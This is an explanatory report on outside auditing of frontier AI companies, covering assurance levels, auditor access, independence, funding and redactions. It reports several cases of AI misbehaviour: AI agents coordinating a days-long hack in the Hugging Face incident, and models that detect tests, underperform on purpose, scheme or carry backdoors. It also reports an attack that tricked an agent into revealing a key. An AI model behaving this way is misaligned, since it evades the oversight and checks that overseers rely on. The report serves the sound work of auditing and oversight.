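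At AAL-4, or very high assurance, auditors assume that the company will try to deceive them. They use tamper-evident records and checks built into the hardware, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and inspect sites without warning. Several independently selected teams do the work, so the result doesn't depend on any one team. Brundage and colleagues take the idea from arms control and call it "treaty-grade" because governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China. If a company claimed that its models were below a weapons-related threshold, the auditors could say that this was true of every model it had trained or run, including any it had tried to hide. They could still be deceived through a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

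Moving from AAL-2 to AAL-4 mostly increases confidence that the company has shown the auditor everything and told the truth about it. It adds much less confidence that the tests measure biological risk well. An AAL-4 auditor could be almost sure of having tested every model and still not know whether a trial with novices predicts what a determined group could do in a year. AAL-3 auditors would also study the models' internal workings in depth, which might help.

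### Which levels the proposal recommends

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might be defined as one that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. Both levels need research into how to prove that a company has left nothing out, monitor it continuously, and still protect its secrets. They also ask the leading companies to run early pilots of both.

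The table gives the paper's estimates from January 2026. The costs are loose guesses, which the paper offers "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027, with significant investment soon |
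| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027, with significant investment soon |

Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend which level audits of each kind of frontier AI should eventually reach, because more confidence costs more money and the right balance depends on risks that are still changing. As a general rule, they say auditors should aim higher where a mistake would do more harm or where the company has strong reasons to cut corners.

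### Objections to the grades

One objection is that the levels gain credibility from accounting terms, though AI auditing lacks accounting's track record. "Limited assurance" is an accounting term, as is "reasonable assurance", which the paper's glossary equates with AAL-2. Accountancy has a code of ethics, quality controls and, in the United States, a board that inspects auditors' work. AI auditors have very little of this, but a reader who recognises the terms may suppose they have all of it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, although METR does not claim to have done an audit.

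They concede that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They include it because it still gives readers meaningful evidence beyond a company's assessment of itself. That is a fair reason to do the work, but a weaker reason to call it an audit.

The comparison between AAL-2 and reasonable assurance is harder to defend. The PCAOB requires financial auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that accounts are free of material misstatement, whether caused by error or fraud. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Their work therefore falls short of reasonable assurance because it doesn't rule out deception, which would worry someone who distrusts AI companies.

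However, accountants do not always meet their own standard. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the US markets regulator, the SEC, reports shortcomings in how auditors handle that responsibility. Brundage and colleagues also think financial audits have a weak record against deliberate fraud, and they do not present accounting as a model to copy in every respect. They want auditors either to say that some kinds of deception are out of scope, or to get unusually deep access and test much harder. The AALs are consistent with that advice, with deception largely out of scope at the first two levels and in scope at the last two. This is more candid than financial auditing, where much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but it only helps people who know which level an audit reached and what that level means.

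A single grade also combines aspects of an audit that can vary independently. An assessor might have free access to a company's staff and internal messages for two weeks but no chance to test its models, and no AAL describes that well. The IAASB lets a practitioner give separate conclusions on separate aspects of a subject, each with its own grade. An AI auditor could do the same, giving moderate assurance on biological tests, for example, and limited assurance on the protection of model weights. Brundage and colleagues call their levels "preliminary sketches" and want others to specify them more rigorously, so they could probably accept this change.

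Grades may also let a company avoid a stricter audit. If it withholds records that an AAL-2 auditor needs, the two sides might quietly agree to call the result AAL-1. In accounting, the IAASB forbids a practitioner who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance from switching to limited assurance for that reason. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which should discourage the tactic. Neither rule stops a company from asking for the lower grade at the start.

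The levels describe what auditors do, but nobody has shown how often auditors at each level are right. Months of work with internal records probably produce fewer mistakes than weeks of outside testing, but there are too few audits to check. Brundage and colleagues propose having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Persistent disagreement would show that the levels are unreliable, but agreement would be weaker evidence that they are reliable, because two auditors using the same tests could both miss the same dangerous ability.

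## What an auditor needs to see

The AI Assurance Levels rise largely with how much a company lets its auditor examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual classification of that access, with three terms taken from software testing. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's inner workings, and grey-box access is anything in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built and uses the system.

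### Six kinds of access

A finer division gives six kinds. Each row of the table assumes that the auditor has only the access named there.

| Access | A claim the auditor can check | A claim the auditor cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the released model | The product refuses plain requests for help making a nerve agent | No wording gets round the refusals |
| Querying a version without safeguards | With its filters off, the model scores below a set threshold on laboratory questions | Further training would not raise the score |
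| Written reasoning | The model wrote down no plan to cheat in these tests | Nothing unwritten influenced its answers |
| Weights and internal activity | A given amount of further training leaves the score below the threshold | The company monitors every copy its own staff use |
| Training data, logs, incident records and internal documents | The company ran the tests its policy promised | No serious incident went unrecorded |
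| Interviews with staff | The engineers on duty know who can stop a launch | The model does not hide its abilities from them |

An auditor who queries the released product sees what customers see. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so a clean result covers only the wordings the auditor tested. The auditor also can't tell which part of the product produced a response. If a chatbot declines to give a nerve agent recipe, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked an answer the model would have given.

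Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version of their model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to such versions because they show how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this text from customers. Reading it can help an auditor tell whether a model failed a test deliberately or because it lacked the knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading such reasoning. But a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

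An auditor who has the model's weights can run tests that questioning alone doesn't allow. Gradients measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. The auditor can use them to calculate, instead of guessing, which wording is likely to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The auditor can also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, can reveal abilities the model already had but didn't show when questioned.

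None of that shows how the company behaves, so the auditor also needs the company's records. A reviewer who reads the design of a biological weapons test may notice that it measures only general knowledge of microbiology, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that a review of methods can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

Interviews can fill gaps in the records. For example, if a log shows that a manager approved a launch four minutes after receiving the safety report, the manager can say whether anyone had read it. But staff can't report what they don't know, including any abilities that a model hides from them as well as from auditors.

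### Why querying was not enough, and what has changed

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of leading models had, as far as the public knew, mostly queried the models and read summaries from the developer. The researchers argued that querying a model is an unreliable way to find unusual failures, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). A developer who knows the auditor's questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The researchers concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had, and should get more access when people want closer scrutiny.

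*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to querying. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, which leaves open whether more is necessary. Querying carries less risk for the company than deeper access and works on models of any design. The paper also holds that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, which is harder to accept now that some models can detect when they are being tested.

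What auditors can examine has also changed since 2024. Casper and colleagues' table of techniques has no entry for written reasoning, and their list of outside-the-box information doesn't mention interviews. Some companies now let outsiders do much more than query their models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to give assessors checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Checkpoints matter because none of the four categories specifies which version of a model the auditor sees.

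### Before the final checkpoint

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. Companies use their models internally, often long before release. During that time, a model with unintended goals might start running unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers or tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy in use, and a test of the model can't show that. Apollo also cites evaluation awareness, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

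Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated a hack lasting several days. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so a test of that checkpoint could not have caught it. The incident is convincing evidence that audits should start before the final checkpoint. It is weaker evidence that an outsider with wide access would have caught the problem, since OpenAI's own staff had at least as much access and did not prevent the hack.

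Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) explains what outsiders could look for during training. It focuses on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model can escape detection at the final checkpoint only if it avoids visibly bad behaviour when watched and its reasoning is too opaque for people to predict what it would do elsewhere. The tendency to scheme might appear midway through training, while people can still recognise it, and later become hidden.

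An auditor could test checkpoints from different points in training to see when the tendency appeared. But the auditor would need the training data to see whether the company's training had rewarded the behaviour. Apollo also wants to review the decisions that staff made during training. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning, train the model on examples of nicer reasoning, and repeat this until nothing alarming appears. Each step may be sensible, but the model may have learned only to write nicer reasoning. An auditor who saw the final data without the history could easily miss this.

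Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training. When it wrote, nobody had seen a scheming model emerge outside controlled settings, so there was no known case to test the method on. The argument is also weaker for ordinary products. An employer buying a hiring tool, for example, mostly needs to know how the version it will use behaves.

Apollo has a stake in this because it is an embedded evaluator. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's description of the risks doesn't depend on that interest, but its claim that meaningful outside testing *requires* embedding deserves more suspicion. In July it had proposed a less demanding start, in which outsiders send a fixed set of tests and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the full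 results. This involves no embedding, but the outsiders would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly and could not follow up on surprising results as easily.

### Documents and people

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily." He thinks access to data is not enough, and said that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

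The investigation of the Hugging Face incident partly supports his view. Its three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that they faced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The agents had also left about 1.2 million file fragments on an unauthorised message board. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read this material, which cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. They repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise their processing limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

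They still produced a detailed public report, so Chiodo exaggerates when he equates a million documents with nothing. His point is probably stronger for a company's decisions than for a model's behaviour, because AI agents leave transcripts of what they did and often why, while a manager can overrule a safety team in a conversation that nobody records. An engineer can also quickly tell an auditor which log to open first.

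More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as a company's senior risk assessors, and to have candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. But companies may restrict how auditors use those conversations. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Much of an interview's value to a published audit may therefore be in helping the auditor decide where to look.

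### Why companies restrict access, and what can be done about it

Companies have good reasons to withhold some material. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards, and a competitor with enough of the model's written reasoning could train an imitation. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law limits access to some datasets, that export controls may keep some information from foreign nationals, and that an auditor who serves several developers might carry secrets between them. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders may be unable to repeat a company's tests perfectly if the tests rely on sensitive intellectual property or on infrastructure the company can't share securely.

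Other objections are more self-serving. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

An assessor can also become a target for thieves. In February 2026, METR (2026) described its defences, which included security tests and audits at least once a year. The following month, attackers found a server where one of its researchers was running AI agents. They got an agent to reveal its key to a developer's public models, then used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, as METR (2026) later disclosed. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing its systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally left some sensitive model data in a database that outsiders could in principle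 have read. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident, and it has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

These incidents are a good reason to keep secrets on the developer's machines, but a weaker reason to stop an assessor from examining them there. Apollo Research distinguishes between secrets by how much information a thief would need to take. "Diffuse" secrets, such as training data, are valuable mainly in bulk. An auditor can study them on the developer's hardware while the developer limits how fast data can leave, which makes it impractical to copy a useful amount. "Concentrated" secrets, such as a model's architecture, fit into a few sentences that an auditor could remember. Network controls can't prevent that, so the usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement.

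An auditor can also examine a model's weights without being able to copy them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface. According to their table, this allows every white-box technique they list except copying.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored company devices, or having them work on the company's premises under controlled conditions. They also point to the "clean rooms" that companies use in mergers, where a small team studies confidential files but takes no part in decisions where it could exploit what it learned. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks.

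An auditor who works on the developer's hardware risks exposing the tests to the developer, which might then train its next model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls the need to protect both sides "mutual privacy". One technical answer is a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that can shield data even from the machine's owner. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, though only on small systems not in production. A developer can also promise by contract not to read, keep or train on the tests, but the auditor may have no way to check that it has complied.

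### What is unavailable and what companies withhold

All six kinds of access are technically possible, since a developer's own staff can already use them. If an outside auditor lacks one, the developer has withheld it, for a good or bad reason. Apollo Research thinks developers could start running outsiders' tests on intermediate checkpoints right away. Inspecting training data is harder because outsiders can't develop good methods without access, and developers hesitate to give access until those methods are proven. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, whose secrets matter less, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints.

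Proving that a developer has hidden nothing is difficult, since Brundage and colleagues consider it technically challenging to track how a company has used its computing power. IAPS also warns that competition may push companies towards models that don't reason in text people can read, which would leave no readable reasoning for anyone, including the developer, to examine.

Some records may never have existed. If a developer did not write down why it changed a training run, it has no record to show a reviewer, even if it is willing. This problem looks fairly easy to fix for future models, since Apollo Research thinks developers could probably agree on a common way to document such decisions and share a redacted log.

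## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor with access to every log at an AI company may still go easy on the company. The auditor might want the next contract, have friends on the team being audited, or have signed an agreement that lets the company delete the most damaging passages from the report. When Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access in October 2026, it said evaluators need independence as well as expertise. They should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

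Besides ownership and money, an auditor's independence depends on who chooses the auditor, who sets the scope, who can end the engagement, who controls publication, and what personal or commercial ties the auditor has. An assessor can be independent in some of these ways but not others. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, but it can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic lets it.

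In the United States, many of the rules for financial auditors come from the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The table compares these rules with usual practice at frontier AI developers. Brundage and colleagues describe assessments at these companies as voluntary for the developer and subject to contracts that the developer and assessor negotiate privately.

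| Question | Auditor of a US-listed company | Outside assessor of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | A committee of independent directors | Usually the developer |
| Who pays? | The company, at a fee the committee sets | Donors, the developer, or both |
| Who sets the scope? | Auditing standards, which cover the accounts as a whole | A private contract |
| Who can end the engagement? | The company, which must report the change and hire another auditor | The developer, which may then go without |
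| Who controls publication? | The auditor words the opinion, and the company must file it | The contract, which often includes a redaction right |
| Which ties are off limits? | Shares in the client, many kinds of consulting, and some job moves without a waiting period | Whatever the assessor's own policy excludes |

Companies pay both their financial auditors and their AI assessors, so payment alone does not explain why people trust financial auditors more. The law requires the financial audit, and the PCAOB can inspect the auditor's files. An AI assessor has to rely mostly on contracts and the company's promises.

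### Choosing and dismissing the auditor

A company that picks its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues say this has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they propose standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to do so. Standard terms would stop a developer from bargaining down an auditor's access or right to publish, but the developer could still choose the auditor with the strongest reputation for leniency.

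The power to dismiss an auditor may matter more. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff know Anthropic can throw them out if they "don't play nice". Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, say more mildly that assessors may avoid findings that would harm their relations with developers, because they need good relations to get access to future models. The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that it cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage.

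A listed company gains little by firing its auditor, since it has to announce the change and find a replacement. An AI developer could accept similar constraints through a contract with a fixed term, a notice period and a duty to publish the reason for any early termination. Gyges wanted Anthropic to go further and sign a legal agreement that gave a "real auditor" enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

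METR's record is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In the original version, METR wrote that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. But this is one case, and criticism of a report's reasoning harms a company much less than a finding that delays a model.

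Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The approach won't create oversight with the power to stop a company, because METR can publish findings but cannot block a release. It could still give governments and the public information they can act on, but that depends heavily on what METR is allowed to publish.

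### When the company pays

In other industries, the company being audited usually pays the auditor, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues call "auditee pays". When auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, they have a reason to be agreeable, and their audits can turn into "rubber stamping", as happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, according to the paper. The bias may be unconscious, and the company doesn't need to ask for a favourable report. Suppose two firms offer to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and one of them delayed another customer's launch last year. A manager with a release date to meet can hire the other firm.

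AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the findings. This rule is necessary but not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on them. Rules in other fields therefore often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Such limits are hard to meet in frontier AI, where there are few clients. If a firm's only clients were six developers paying equal fees, each would supply about 17% of its income. To bring each down to 10%, the firm would have to earn 40% of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, and that a firm could meet it more easily by also working for companies outside frontier AI.

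The paper also considers taking the payment out of the developer's hands:

- **Insurers** could pay for audits of the companies they cover. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want accurate findings. However, an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy, so it has less reason to care about a catastrophe far beyond that limit.
- **Regulators** could run a pool of money and pay auditors from it. If the regulator also assigned the auditors, the developer would neither choose nor pay them, but this would probably need a law.
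- **Business customers** in high-stakes or regulated sectors could pay. A hospital would want to know whether a model is reliable with patient records, but has less reason to pay for a study of what the developer does with unreleased models.
- **The whole industry** could pay a levy, which an industry body or an independent entity would administer. If the developers controlled the industry body, they would still control the money.

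Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. They do not recommend a model, because there is little evidence about how well any of them works, but they want to see progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. The sums are small for this industry. If six developers each paid $2 million a year into a pool, it could fund up to 12 AAL-2 audits a year at the paper's minimum estimate of $1 million each.

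### Donations and free tokens

METR avoids the problem by relying on donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does use "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, for evaluations, research and engineering.

Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and that the free tokens METR receives are worth millions of dollars. The objection is partly right. An assessor has to use a model to test it, and nobody thinks seeing a client's books for free compromises an accountant. But free tokens for METR's general research and engineering save it money, and if a developer withdrew them, METR would have to raise more or do less. METR could answer much of this criticism by publishing the value of the tokens it gets from each company and paying for those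 it does not use to test that company's models.

Gyges also points out that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. According to Gyges, METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. Even if they didn't expect this, METR and Anthropic draw on overlapping groups of wealthy backers, and a rule against taking company money doesn't prevent that.

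Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows funding from developers and their employees and commits the nonprofit to publishing the proportions. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from the companies themselves. By November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. Employees are not a single client, so the 10% and 15% benchmarks do not strictly apply, but 32% is a lot to receive from people who work for a company Transluce may evaluate.

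According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally charges a fair market price for its work, refuses work where the payment depends on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It wants the evaluation field to model itself on larger, well-established industries, and is open to other mechanisms later. Its approach has the usual "auditee pays" conflict of interest, but a fee for a defined piece of work is easy to understand, and the income lets an evaluator hire more people without first persuading donors. None of the three models removes every financial reason to be lenient with a developer.

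### Setting the scope and controlling the report

A company can also get a favourable report from an honest auditor by limiting what the auditor tests. Desai gives the example of an audit firm that agrees to a narrow scope and reports good results, which customers then mistake for a wider endorsement. A financial auditor, by contrast, cannot agree to leave out a company's debts. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the scope if they find something important during the audit. For instance, an auditor hired to test a model's filters might notice that an internal version has none.

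Control over publication is more contentious. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he said that Anthropic would keep the right to redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a company which reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

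Chiodo goes too far, because a report that explained exactly how to get round a model's safeguards would help criminals, and no company would show its training methods to an auditor who was free to publish them. Edwards has the better argument. The rule against removing unfavourable findings is clear only when the company has no other reason to remove them. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new proprietary training method makes a model dangerous. The company can delete the finding on the permitted ground that the method is proprietary, even if it also wants to avoid embarrassment. The rule means little unless somebody outside the company can check the reason given.

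In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for its model Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted text and assessing each of the five redactions (METR, 2026). Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had made the fifth for public safety, and METR would have labelled it more fully. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of the redactions, but they no longer depend on Anthropic's alone.

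METR can also disclose whether Anthropic has used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, as METR did for the acceleration assessment published in November. Readers then know that evidence is missing and roughly how much. Brundage and colleagues would add arbitration for disputed redactions, and would send the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. If the public got only a summary, the auditor would have to attest that it was fair.

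A company's power to block an auditor's whole report is worse for independence than a power to redact it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. This disclosure is useful, but it is weak evidence of how Anthropic uses vetoes in general, because a vetoed review would never have been published. The reviewers expected later work to have different terms.

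Financial auditors, like AI evaluators, publish very little of their evidence. Readers of a company's accounts see a short opinion and none of the working papers behind it. They can accept this more easily because the PCAOB can examine the working papers, while no equivalent body can ask to see what an AI evaluator left out of its report.

### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

Personal ties are the most common complaint about METR. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have a conflict of interest, and so might the accountant's managers, who control the accountant's career.

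*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. If so, the investigator was not examining a spouse's organisation at the time, but the reply doesn't establish whether the appointment was already under discussion, which an accountant's independence check would probably cover.

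Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds similar ties across the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve member organisations share board members, former staff and funders. The follow-up article criticises AEF-1 for missing recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, for being lenient about ties through family and friends, and for letting donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to start an evaluator, and gets a lucrative job offer from her while evaluating the company. The example is exaggerated, but a rule on job offers would be easy to write and would place almost no burden on honest evaluators.

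A strict independence rule could exclude most of the people qualified to evaluate frontier AI. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Many experts hold shares in frontier developers, and former employees may be unable to sell theirs quickly because several of those companies are private.

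The paper compromises by setting stricter rules for lead auditors. They would own no direct equity in the company they audit, while people who had recently left a developer could still work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. A public register would list everyone's ties, and waiting periods would apply to moves between developers and auditors in either direction. A company could still evade these rules by appointing a respectable lead auditor as a front while a subcontractor did the actual auditing.

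Evaluators have adopted parts of this. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer in which they, a spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest, and Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest. Excluding people works best when one person has the conflict, and helps less when the ties run through an organisation's leadership or its whole social circle, because there may be nobody left to take over. Disclosure at least lets readers discount the result, but it doesn't make the evaluator less biased.

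### Getting too comfortable inside

Embedding evaluators in a company creates new ties between them and its staff. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday night, and find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which outsiders come to share the company's point of view without anyone bribing or threatening them.

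Amodei cited banking as a precedent because supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges replies that those supervisors work for the government and have legal authority. Even a supervisor who has grown fond of the bank's staff has an employer and a career that the bank doesn't control, whereas METR needs the company's consent to stay on site.

However, embedding also gives outsiders a better view of how a company works, so keeping them at a distance would protect their detachment but limit their evidence. Using several teams is one partial answer. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed multiple organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company's own staff. A newly arrived second team might object to something the first had got used to. But if all the teams came from the same small circle, they could share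 the same blind spots.

### Staff who talk to the evaluator

An outside evaluator also depends on insiders who are willing to talk. Employees who are unsure which messages to an evaluator could get them fired will probably send few, so the evaluator may miss problems that only insiders know about. A company needs rules about what its staff may send to outsiders, but it could enforce even a reasonable rule selectively against people it finds troublesome.

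Sarbanes–Oxley forbids directors and officers of listed companies from coercing or misleading their financial auditor, and it protects employees who report fraud. An AI developer could offer similar protections by contract, stating before an engagement begins what staff may tell the evaluators without permission and letting someone outside management review any punishment that follows from such a conversation.

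### Who would audit the auditors

Most of these safeguards would be more effective if someone could enforce them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards subject to government approval, inspect auditors' work, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation for serious violations. They want it to have several funding sources and legitimacy in more than one country, so that no single government can capture it.

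They also recommend an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities, so that a firm could qualify to audit information security but not biological risks. Until there is a law, they would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on watchdogs that publish assessments of the auditors. They suggest that lead auditors personally sign their findings, which research has found to improve results in financial auditing.

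Desai also argues for accreditation where appropriate, minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, and independent review of an assessor's work. Desai warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not be objective when it assesses them. Desai's own firm, Schellman, sells accredited services and would benefit if customers insisted on them. Many signatories of the January paper also have an interest, because they work for organisations that might apply for accreditation or help to shape it. These interests are a reason not to let existing providers set the accreditation requirements alone.

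Large assurance firms have formal independence procedures and long experience with controls, but may also sell consulting to the companies they examine. The specialist nonprofits know frontier models well and often refuse consulting work, but have close social ties to the developers. An accreditor could easily favour the nonprofits by checking only for commercial conflicts, or the large firms by looking mainly for established procedures. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the two groups work together, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result.

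## What outside assessors of frontier developers have done so far

A small group of evaluators, most prominently METR, has produced much of the public record on frontier developers. Some had no more access than an ordinary customer, while others spent weeks examining a company's unpublished data. Assessors with less access have generally been freer to publish.

### Tests without the developer's help

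Outside assessors can test a model without the developer's permission if anyone can download it. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks three as having no company involvement. All three date from the first half of 2025 and cover Chinese models: DeepSeek's V3, its R1, and a group of models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The developers could not refuse access or redact the results. METR could measure how the models performed on its tasks, but it could not find out what the developers had tested before release or whether they were using stronger models internally.

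More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR on abilities that matter in AI research. They found that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, which makes assessment harder for outsiders who have only test scores.

### Tests before release

Only the developer has a model before its release, so outsiders need the developer's invitation to evaluate it then. METR marks its other 12 evaluation reports as partnerships. They run from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

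Governments have also tested models at this stage. The US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They measured its abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and checked how well its safeguards worked. Each institute ran its own tests, so a mistake by one would not automatically have affected the other. Their technical report described the methods in detail and included the instructions for the US institute's automated grader. It came out in November, about four weeks after the model's release.

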